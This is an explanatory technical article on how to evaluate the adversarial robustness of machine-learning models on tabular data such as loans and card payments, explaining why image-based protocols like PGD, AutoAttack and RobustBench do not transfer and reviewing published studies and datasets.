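# Security evaluation of machine-learning models on tabular data: protocols, metrics and why image benchmarks do not transfer

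## What a security evaluation measures, and the method inherited from image models

A security evaluation of a machine-learning model measures how often the model still decides correctly when somebody deliberately alters its input, whereas an ordinary accuracy test uses unaltered examples. The tester takes examples that the model gets right, searches for small changes that flip the decision, and counts how often the search succeeds. Researchers worked out most of this procedure in the 2010s on models that classify photographs. Banks, hospitals, insurers and security teams need the same kind of test for models that read rows of a table. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points to the European AI Act's strict robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and warns that a certificate based on a flawed test may be invalid.

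### Tables and the models that read them

Tabular data is data in rows and columns. A row describes one case, such as a card payment or a network connection, and every column has its own meaning, type and scale. Take a loan application with six columns:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | 48,000 |
| Employment status | employed |
| Loan amount | 10,000 |
| Term | 36 months |
| Yearly interest rate | 12% |
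| Monthly instalment | 332.14 |

Five columns hold numbers and one holds a category. Many models accept only numbers, so engineers commonly use one-hot encoding, which turns the category into a list of zeros with a single 1. If the possible statuses are employed, self-employed and unemployed, "employed" becomes 1, 0, 0.

The instalment looks like a sixth independent fact about the applicant, but it follows from the three columns above it by the annuity formula, which gives the constant monthly payment that clears a loan:

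I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here L is the loan amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, R is 0.01 and 1.01 to the power 36 is 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077, or 332.14. Anyone who lowers the loan to 9,000 must also lower the instalment to 298.93, or the row will describe a loan that cannot exist.

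*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists this formula among ten relationships between columns in a dataset modelled on loans from the American lender Lending Club. It also lists 94 limits on the range of single columns and 19 columns that an applicant cannot change. A constraint is a rule that every real row obeys, and a mutable feature is a column whose value the attacker can influence. A valid example is a changed row that breaks no constraint, and a constrained attack searches only among such rows.

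For a long time the strongest models on tables were tree ensembles. A decision tree scores a row through a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the income above 40,000? is the term longer than 48 months?). An ensemble such as a random forest, XGBoost or CatBoost combines the scores of many trees. Neural networks, which pass the numbers of a row through layers of weighted sums, dominate work on images and text but lagged behind trees on tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to mixed column types, differing scales, and meanings specific to each dataset, which make it hard to transfer knowledge from one table to another.

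Tabular foundation models have recently changed that order. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. Given labelled rows as context, it predicts the labels of new rows without retraining. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was largest where data was scarce or defaults were rare. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own latest model, foundation models now lead the standard benchmarks. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks stayed ahead on very large tables and on tests where the new rows come from a later period or from a source absent from the training data, such as a different hospital. A tester in late 2026 may therefore find any of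 these models in use and cannot assume that the model is tree-based.

Attackers usually have an obvious motive. An applicant whom the model would reject wants the loan, and a thief wants a payment with a stolen card to pass as normal. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies, including attacks on credit scoring, fraud detection, phishing filters and intrusion detection. It gives an example of how small a change might be enough, in which a fraudulent payment goes undetected once its amount is raised from 100 to 101 euros. In such settings, only one class has members who gain by being misclassified, and it is called the critical class. Honest customers, for example, have no reason to disguise their payments as fraud. Simonetto and colleagues therefore attacked only rejected loans, botnet traffic, malware and phishing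 addresses.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input of a finished model and leaves its training data alone.

### The adversarial example

The changed input that fools the model is an adversarial example. Write f for the model, x for the original input and y for its correct label. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the model errs on x′. The second is that x′ is close to x, where p determines how distance is measured and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. There is also an unstated assumption that y is still the true label after the change. This assumption is nearly always safe for photographs, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel changes slightly, but it is often unsafe for tables.

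The distance is a p-norm of the list of changes δ = x′ − x. The general formula raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results up and takes the p-th root. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in wide use. L0 counts how many numbers changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, however many other numbers moved as well. Three different changes to an input of three numbers show how far these measures can disagree:

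| Change δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3 | 3.46 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An L0 budget of 1 allows only the last row, while an L∞ budget of 4 allows only the other two. The choice of norm therefore determines which attacks are possible. Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had used them, and conceded that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

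A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, so a norm and a budget are only part of it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access and called this both conservative and realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting inputs against the target.

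Three numbers then describe the outcome. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds changes within the budget that flip 300 of those 900. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the model gets right, is 90%. Robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack, is 60%. The attack success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%. The last two figures have different denominators, so they do not add up to 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that they add up only when the tester computes both on inputs the model originally classified correctly.

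### Projected gradient descent

Image researchers turned these definitions into a fixed routine. They took a public dataset such as CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and chose a norm and a budget, most often L∞ with ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps. Then they ran an attack, which for years was usually projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard.

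PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which tells for every input number whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
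4. Pull any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

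Mądry and colleagues used this same budget and step size on CIFAR-10. Their network was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from attacked images instead of clean ones, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under an older attack that takes one large step along the gradient's sign, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty steps.

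All three attacks targeted the same network with the same budget and differed only in search effort. The main weakness of this approach is that a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so any robust accuracy measured by running an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

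Mądry and colleagues were optimistic that the upper bound was fairly tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

### AutoAttack and the public leaderboard

That optimism proved unjustified when PGD was used on other people's defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two features of PGD: its fixed step size, which the evaluator has to choose and which strongly affects the result, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can cause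 this by accident by multiplying all of the model's internal scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every input value, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to show much more accurately how weak the model was.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps of 2ε and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled, and then resume from the best point found so far. One version keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has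 no effect. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradient and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than ten percentage points. The papers came from leading conferences, and some of their authors had tried to follow published guidelines for sound evaluation. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a "minimal test" that any new defence should face, not as the strongest possible attack.

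RobustBench is a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and perturbation budgets. The budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2, and the budget for ImageNet is 4/255 under L∞. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model and list its clean and robust accuracy. If an outsider finds a stronger attack, they also publish the lower robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard in four settings: CIFAR-10 under both norms, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under L∞. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reached 75.28% robust accuracy. Robustness to small perturbations thus remains largely unsolved even on images, and in *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that the field's attention has moved to language models.

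RobustBench also excludes models that make random choices while classifying, models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, and models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool, and that each would need an attack tailored to it. On images, excluding models with zero gradients leaves out little, since they knew of no competitive defence that relied on them. A decision tree, however, gives the same score for every income between two adjacent thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

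## Which parts of the image method fail on tables

A tester who runs PGD on a tree ensemble gets back little more than the attack's random starting points, because a gradient of zero gives it no direction to move in. The resulting robust accuracy may look excellent, but it is worthless as evidence. Useful gradients are one of seven assumptions behind the image protocol, and tables can break all seven:

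1. The model has useful gradients.
2. All inputs share one type and one scale.
3. Every point in the permitted range is a possible input.
4. A change with a small norm preserves the meaning of the input.
5. A human eye can judge whether somebody has tampered with the input.
6. The attacker can change every input.
7. The classes are about equally common, and all errors cost the same.

### Gradients

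Some studies of attacks that need gradients leave out tree models. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks, four of them from image research, on five public tables. They acknowledged that models like XGBoost do well on tables, but excluded them because all five attacks need gradients. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) included XGBoost in *FraudBench*, a benchmark of models for fraud and loan default. They treated the results of their gradient attack on XGBoost as placeholders and relied mainly on Square Attack, which only queries the model. Square Attack is also the only one of AutoAttack's four components that can work on a tree ensemble.

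Neural networks have gradients, but the gradient for a categorical feature may be meaningless. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call it "arbitrary at best". Suppose an engineer codes "employed" as 0, "self-employed" as 1 and "unemployed" as 2. An attack that follows a positive gradient then moves towards "unemployed" only because the engineer gave that category the highest number. One-hot coding removes this false order, but most points between its codes do not represent any category.

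### Types and scales

In a photograph, a budget of 8 steps means the same thing for every colour value. In the loan application, a budget of 8 in the original units would allow a trivial change of 8 in the yearly income but a very large change of 8 percentage points in the interest rate. Mathov and colleagues used one dataset whose smallest and largest values differed by about a thousand, and another where they differed by about a billion.

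Engineers therefore rescale the columns first, but the size of the change a budget allows then depends on the scaling method. Min-max scaling maps each column's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. Standardisation measures each value in standard deviations from the column's average. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 20,000. A budget of 0.1 allows a change of 100,000 under min-max scaling and 2,000 under standardisation. Under min-max scaling, a single very high income in the data can greatly increase how much an attacker may change every other applicant's income.

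Rescaling numeric columns does not make their distances comparable to those between categories. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that changing one category to another always produces the same large L2 distance, while a much smaller change to a number may fool the model equally well. With one-hot encoding, going from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes two entries by 1 each, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Under min-max scaling, raising an income from the lowest in the table to the highest is a distance of only 1. An L2 budget of 1.2 would therefore let an attacker change an income to any value in the column's range but not change "employed" to "self-employed". Under L∞, changing the category needs a budget of 1, which also lets every numeric column take any value in its range.

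### Rows that cannot exist

Changing the numbers in a table row can produce an invalid record, whereas any grid of pixel values is an image, even if it looks like noise. For example, an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 might start from an applicant whose employment status is "employed", coded (1, 0, 0). If the gradient is negative for the first and third entries and positive for the second, one step of 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.1, −0.1). Clipping the negative entry gives (0.9, 0.1, 0), which does not encode any employment status.

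An image attack applied to a loan application can produce an applicant who is 90% employed and 10% self-employed, which no application form can record. A neural network will still compute a score for this row, and the score may well lead to approval. If the tester counts that approval as a success, the results include an attack that nobody can carry out.

The obvious repair is to round the entries, or to set the largest to 1 and the others to 0. Both give (1, 0, 0), the original row, so the attack has no effect. More iterations of PGD would not help, because the projection keeps every entry within 0.1 of its starting value. With a budget of ε, the first entry can fall only to 1 − ε and another can rise only to ε. The largest entry changes only if ε is greater than 1 − ε, so the repair restores the original category for any budget below 0.5.

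Zeng and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 and repaired one-hot codes in this way after every step. Their equations imply that the repaired attack could never change one card type to another, so all its successes must have come from other columns. The 2024 study by He and colleagues seems to show the same effect at a budget of 0.3. The Adult census data in that study has four numeric and eight categorical columns. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large gradient step, changed 3.7 columns per row on average, about as many as if it had altered only the numbers. A real applicant can change a category by ticking a different box, so an attack that tests for this has to swap whole categories instead of making small changes to their codes.

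Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, list three ways in which an attack can break a one-hot code: an entry other than 0 or 1, more than one active entry, or no active entry. Their open-source tool, AURORA, includes constrained attacks that repair the code, and it gives invalid rows less weight in the final score. Under its published formulas, however, this penalty applies only beyond a certain distance from the original row, so an invalid row close to the original can still count in full if the tester uses the unconstrained attacks.

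Numeric columns have limits as well. The number of children, for example, must be a whole number. Other rules link columns, as the annuity formula does for the loan. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which must change whenever height or weight does.

### Meaning and the human eye

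Even a row that could exist may no longer deserve its old label. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column has changed, so the L0 distance between the two records is 1, the smallest possible. But an applicant without a job is a greater risk, and a model that now rejects the loan is probably right. A tester who keeps the old label will record this correct decision as an error. (Researchers dispute whether meaning matters at all when the attacker is simply lying to get the loan.)

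Image researchers could justify a small limit on perturbation size by saying that people would not notice the change. That is harder to argue for tabular data such as loan applications. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), most people can tell what a picture shows and whether it looks altered, whereas judging a row takes expert knowledge, and the expert is likely to look only at the columns that matter most for the decision. Itzhakev and colleagues object that having an expert check every row is neither objective nor practical. They add that changing even a few columns can make them inconsistent with the rest of the row, which anomaly detection software may detect.

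When a reader can compare both versions, changes to a table are easier to notice than changes to an image, as He et al. (2024) argue. Their example pairs an altered photograph of a koala, which looks the same as the original, with an altered diabetes record, in which anyone can spot the new values. But a loan officer sees only the altered record, where a false income looks like any other. Often no person reads the record at all. Zeng et al. note that reviewing every card payment by hand would cost too much, so models do most of the screening. The altered row then has to get past automatic checks, and it hardly matters whether a person would notice the change.

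### Columns out of the attacker's reach

Someone who uploads a photograph controls every pixel, and PGD under L∞ relies on this by changing nearly every pixel value at each step. The data in a row of a bank's table comes from several sources. Zeng and colleagues assume that a borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's purpose, amount and term, but cannot edit the credit bureau's records or the lender's internal risk scores. Mathov and colleagues treated 22 of 52 columns as fixed in a dataset of loan requests, 81 of 126 in a dataset of intensive-care patients, and 48 of 157 in a dataset of Airbnb listings.

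An attack that can change every column assumes that a borrower can tamper with credit bureau records as well as misstate their income. This can mislead a bank choosing between two models. If one relies mostly on stated income and the other on bureau records, a borrower can fool the first far more easily, but the two may look equally weak under this attack.

### Rare classes and unequal errors

Overall accuracy is a reasonable summary on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally large. In the four datasets of FraudBench, the class of interest makes up between 0.17% and 20% of the rows. At 0.17%, a batch of 10,000 card payments contains 17 frauds. A model that catches 12 of them and raises no false alarms makes five errors, so its clean accuracy is 99.95%. If attackers then disguise those 12 so that the model misses all 17 frauds, its robust accuracy is still 99.83%.

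A model that approves every payment catches no fraud, but its clean accuracy is 99.83%. No attack can lower that figure, because the model's decision never changes.

Overall robust accuracy also treats all errors alike, even though the bank loses the stolen amount when it misses a fraud and may only have to make a phone call after a false alarm. Attacking every row, as in an image evaluation, would also count errors outside the critical class that benefit no attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one study as an exception to the usual practice because it measured an attack's success by the money the bank lost.

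### Are models on tables as easy to fool as image models?

None of this makes models on tables safe. Mathov and colleagues argue that models trained on mixed columns are just as susceptible to attack as models trained on images. They expected most real targets to be tree-based, and so could not rely on the target's gradients. Instead they trained a surrogate, a neural network that does the same job as the target. Its first part turns a row, categories included, into a short list of continuous numbers, and its second part makes the prediction from that list. The attack on the surrogate goes as follows:

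1. Among the columns that the attacker can change, pick the one with the largest gradient that the attack has not yet picked.
2. Adjust all the columns picked so far, so as to push the prediction away from the correct answer.
3. Move every column back to a value that it is allowed to take.
4. Repeat until the surrogate errs or no changeable columns are left.

They tried this on 500 rows from each of three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a customer would repay a loan, whether an intensive-care patient would die, and what an Airbnb listing would cost. Then they gave the altered rows to three tree-based models: a single decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine. In a second version, they picked columns by their importance to the tree model under attack, which requires some access to that model.

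| Dataset | Columns changed, on average | Success on the surrogate | Success on the tree models | Success on the tree models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan requests | 2.3 of 52 | 98.2% | 36–38% | 42–48% |
| Intensive care | 3.5 of 126 | 94.4% | 20–27% | 36–61% |
| Airbnb prices | 5.3 of 157 | 99.8% | 14–21% | 30–33% |

The experiment shows that changing a handful of columns is often enough to fool a model on mixed data, but it included no image model, so it does not show that such models are as weak as image models. The near-perfect success rates are for a surrogate the researchers built themselves, and most of the altered rows failed to fool the tree models in the first version. The limit on changes was also loose, since the attack could alter every changeable column if necessary. Step 3 checks each column separately, so it could still let through a row in which somebody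 dies before being born, the researchers' own example of an inconsistent row.

Later tests with standard image attacks also found serious weaknesses. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such attacks on four kinds of model and 11 tables. On a table of electricity data, every attack had a high success rate. On the Adult data, two transformer networks withstood larger attack budgets than a simpler network and a linear model. But eight of the 11 tables had no categorical features, and none of the models was tree-based, so the benchmark mostly left out the cases where image attacks have difficulty.

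*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested attacks on a neural network trained on loans from the Prosper marketplace. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays; random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.698 on unaltered rows, about 0.59 under the FGSM and PGD attacks, and 0.545 under DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the model's decision flips.

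These experiments are good evidence that tabular models share the vulnerability found in image models. The image test protocol does not transfer to tables, however, because a large drop in performance under PGD shows that a model is fragile but not how often a real borrower could exploit this. That depends on which rows can exist and which columns the borrower controls.

### What carries over

Reporting the worst case is as useful on tables as on images. Suppose a model classifies ten rows correctly. One attack fools it on rows 1 to 3, and another on rows 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 70% under the first attack and 60% under the second, an average of 65%. But an attacker who can try both will succeed on six rows, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 40%. AutoAttack calculates the worst case this way, row by row. AURORA reports both an average over its attacks and a worst case, but its worst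 case uses only the most effective attack for each aim. In this example, that would give 60%.

The same example shows why a tester should use an ensemble of attacks. The case for an ensemble is, if anything, stronger on tables, because a gradient attack may fail on a categorical feature whose value a search method can swap. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one such ensemble, Constrained Adaptive Attack, which tries a fast gradient attack first and runs a slower genetic search only on the rows where the gradient attack fails.

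Testers should still adapt their attacks to the defence. One defence by Simonetto and colleagues adds columns computed from the existing ones. Every genuine row satisfies the rules linking the new columns to the old ones, but an attacker who ignores these rules will probably break them. An attacker who knows about the added columns can account for the rules, so a test with an unadapted attack may overstate the protection.

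Much of the search procedure used in image attacks also carries over to tables, with modifications. Of the 19 gradient attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 are adaptations of image attacks. Most of these add a projection that moves the row back to permitted values, or a penalty for breaking a constraint.

The review also shows how unevenly researchers have adapted the rest of the protocol. The reviewers searched four academic databases in February and March 2025 and found 853 papers after removing duplicates. Of these, 22 proposed a new attack on tabular models and met the other criteria. The reviewers found another 31 by following citations and searching Google Scholar. For each of the 53 papers, they recorded whether it considered, only acknowledged or ignored each of eight practical concerns.

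| Concern | Papers that considered it, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Success of the attack | 53 |
| Feasibility: whether the altered row obeys the rules of the data | 44 |
| Suitability of the datasets | 30 |
| Performance against a defence | 19 |
| Efficiency | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
| Plausibility: whether the altered row looks realistic | 11 |
| Preservation of meaning | 6 |

The feasibility figure is less impressive than it looks, because a paper needed only a simple range check to qualify. Only 13 papers handled fixed columns, permitted values and relations between columns together. Of the 19 papers that tested a defence, 15 tested only one. In 34 papers, the attack's objective still included a p-norm. The reviewers counted only papers that propose new attacks, and left out those that mainly study defences or apply existing attacks.

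The review's tables list public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks. A sentence in its discussion mistakenly gives 21 as the number without code, but *The Forgotten Domain*, the reviewers' own summary, confirms that about a third have code. A tester who wants to use one of the other 40 will probably have to rebuild it from the paper.

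## Choosing the data: public benchmarks and company tables

A tester learns little from attacking a model that nobody else has a reason to attack. Two of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed ran attacks on Iris, a table of flower measurements from 1936. A model trained on Iris predicts a flower's species from four measurements. Nobody profits from a wrong prediction, so a tester cannot say what an attacker would want or which measurements they could falsify.

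### What a security test needs from its data

Phishing data is a better choice because it involves a real attacker. Each row describes a web page or address, and the attacker behind a fraudulent one wants it to pass the filter and can change it. Botnet traffic and card fraud also involve attackers with a motive to evade detection.

That is not enough if the tester does not know what the columns mean. A popular public dataset of European card payments has this problem. *SecureBank* (2025), which used it to test a fraud model, reports that 492 of the 284,807 payments are fraudulent. Time and amount have their own columns, but the other 28, labelled V1 to V28, hold anonymised numbers whose meaning is undisclosed. If an attack lowers V14 by 0.3 and the model approves a fraudulent payment, the tester cannot tell whether a thief could cause that change or whether it would force V3 to change as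 well. Three papers in the review still report attacks on this dataset.

Defining constraints requires the same documentation. Simonetto and colleagues could apply the annuity formula to the Lending Club loans only because they knew which columns held the amount, the term and the interest rate.

The data should also be recent, because attackers change their methods. Every row should have a date so that the tester can train the model on older rows and attack it on newer ones, as would happen in real use.

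### The datasets in published attack papers

The 53 papers used 61 datasets, including 29 on cybersecurity and 10 on finance, where attackers are easy to imagine. Others contain telescope readings, robot movements or faults in steel plates. One paper tested its attack on six datasets covering flowers, wine, breast cancer, telescope readings, robot movements and email spam, and only the spam data involves an attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that datasets without an attacker are useful for controlled experiments, and suspect that researchers use them because the field has no standard benchmark.

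Few papers share a dataset, which makes their results hard to compare. The review puts the number of datasets that appear in only one paper at 32 in one place and 34 in another, but its table of datasets shows 35. Twelve papers use one dataset, 22 use two, and the other 19 use three to six. Using one dataset can be reasonable for a narrow application such as fraud detection, but the result may then depend on that dataset's quirks.

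Many of the datasets are also old. The reviewers count 12 from before 2010, although the dates in their reference list give 13. NSL-KDD, the most popular, is used in eight papers. It is a 2009 revision of network traffic data published in 1999. If a model withstands attacks on this data, that is little evidence that it would resist a present-day intruder.

### How company tables differ

Even recent, well-documented public tables may differ from company tables. The most direct evidence comes from SAP, whose software many large firms use to manage orders, production and deliveries. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compares 557 prediction tasks from SAP's internal collection with 276 public ones. The internal tasks were selected from 2,000 by keeping those on which a basic model beat a naive guess by at least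 20% without being almost perfect. Of the public tasks, 260 came from six general benchmarks and 16 from two industrial collections, TabReD and SALT.

| Property | How the study measured it | Company tables, compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Column types | Share of columns holding text, categories or codes | Mostly such columns, where public tables are mostly numeric |
| Repetition | Bits per cell after compressing the table | More repetitive |
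| Drift | Difference in compressed size between training and test rows | More drift |
| Number of classes | Count of possible answers; over 100 is "high" | More classes |
| Imbalance | Frequency of the commonest class divided by the median class frequency; over 3 is "high" | More imbalanced |

Drift means that the rows a model meets in use differ from those it learned from. The study's measure of it is crude. With E for the number of bits per cell after compression, the formula is

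drift = (E_train − min(E_train, E_test)) / max(E_train, E_test)

If the training rows need 10 bits per cell and the test rows 8, drift is 2/10, or 0.2, which the study classes as high. If the training rows need 8 and the test rows 10, drift is 0, however different the rows are. The formula would also miss a change that leaves the data equally repetitive, such as a doubling of every price. The finding that company data drifts more is plausible, because businesses change, but this formula supports it only weakly.

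Kim and colleagues then compared seven methods on the company tasks and the 260 general public tasks. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, both tabular foundation models, did very well on the public tasks, but on the company tasks they did worse than a random forest with default settings. ConTextTab, a foundation model that uses a small language model to read text in cells, did well on the company tasks and slightly less well on the public ones. Only AutoGluon, a tool that automatically combines many models, kept a mostly consistent rank.

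This ranking warrants caution. The company data is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Schambach is also a co-author of ConTextTab. The study did not include TabPFN-3 or TabPFN-3.5. Every model ran with default preprocessing, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge could bias the results.

The preprocessing may partly explain the poor results on SAP's tables. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 public tables with text columns, compared models that read text directly with models that receive it as numbers from a separate language model. The best results came from pairing such a language model with an advanced tabular model such as TabPFN-2.5 or TabICLv2, and these pairs beat ConTextTab. But STRABLE has its own conflict of interest, because some of its authors work for Prior Labs, the maker of TabPFN. The public tables it uses may also differ from SAP's.

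The study's main limit for security testing is that Kim and colleagues attacked none of the models. If accuracy ranks change between public and company tables, robustness ranks may change too, but the study didn't test this inference. It does support caution in choosing which model to test, since the leader on a public benchmark may be a poor choice for the company's own data.

### What company data means for an attack

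Company tables are full of codes and IDs that look like numbers. Kim and colleagues give the example of material number 1000023, which may be a turbine for one customer and a cardboard box for another. Adding 1 to it gives an unrelated product, or none at all, rather than a slightly different turbine.

Attack software that guesses column types from the values can easily mistake other columns for numeric ones. Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, examined a sample of 100 tables of SAP customer data. A standard data-analysis tool classed 45% of the columns as numeric, although the database stored only 14% of them as numbers. Column names offer little help because they are often abbreviations such as MANDT or STLNR. The tester should take the types from the database and ask someone who knows the system what each column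 means.

Swapping whole codes avoids meaningless arithmetic but makes the search much larger. If a row has three code columns with 5,000 possible values each, there are 14,997 ways to change one code and about 125 billion combinations of all three. The attacker may be unable to make most of these changes. For example, a supplier can choose which product to put on an invoice but probably cannot submit it under another supplier's number.

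Repetitive data may help the defender. If nearly every order from one factory has the same currency and shipping code, software can flag an unusual combination even when it breaks no written rule. Having many classes makes it harder to define a successful attack. Suppose a model assigns each invoice to one of 200 clerks for approval. A fraudster gains only if the invoice goes to a less careful clerk, so counting every wrong assignment as a successful attack would overstate the danger.

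**Units in another column.** Kim and colleagues point out that one quantity column may mix pieces, tons and hours, with the unit stored in another column. A budget based on the quantity column's overall spread then has no clear meaning, because a change of 5 could be five screws or five tons of steel. An attacker can also change the record without changing the delivery. Rewriting 500 kilograms as 0.5 tons alters two cells but describes the same amount, so the attack succeeds if the model's decision flips. By contrast, changing only the unit from kilograms to tons alters one cell but multiplies the amount by a thousand.

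**Disguised missing values.** On average, 43% of the cells in the tables that Bodensohn and colleagues studied were empty, compared with 7–12% in four public collections, most of them drawn from the web. Other cells held dummy values such as 00000 to mark missing values. Kim and colleagues also mention 00000000 and empty text. An attack that treats a missing date of 00000000 as an ordinary number may change it to 00000003, which is neither a date nor a valid marker for a missing one. Dummy values can also make correct rules look wrong. A genuine order with a dummy value for its delivery date will fail a check that delivery comes after ordering, so the tester should run every rule on unaltered rows first.

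Leaving a field blank can be an attack. If the form allows blanks, an applicant with a poor employment history may do better by omitting that history than by lying about it.

**Columns computed from other tables.** Fraud models rarely use only the current payment. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that combine each new payment with the customer's history to compute columns such as the number of payments in the past day or the average amount over 30 days. The attacker can submit payments but cannot edit these columns directly, so an attack that succeeds by changing the computed row may require values that no series of payments would produce.

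Suppose a customer has made nine payments of 100 euros in the past 30 days, and a thief now makes one of 1,000. The count becomes 10, the total 1,900 and the average 190. An attack on the computed row might lower only the average, to 120. To lower the real average that far without stealing less, the thief would have to make about six extra payments of 1 euro, which would bring it to 119. But the count would then be 16, and a burst of tiny payments may itself look suspicious. A realistic test therefore alters the payments and recomputes the row with the bank's software.

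### Attack tests on real bank tables

A few researchers have tested attacks on company data. For *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas on a random forest that approves or rejects overdrafts. The model had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. Each row had 46 columns drawn from about a dozen sources, and an attacker could influence 16 of those columns.

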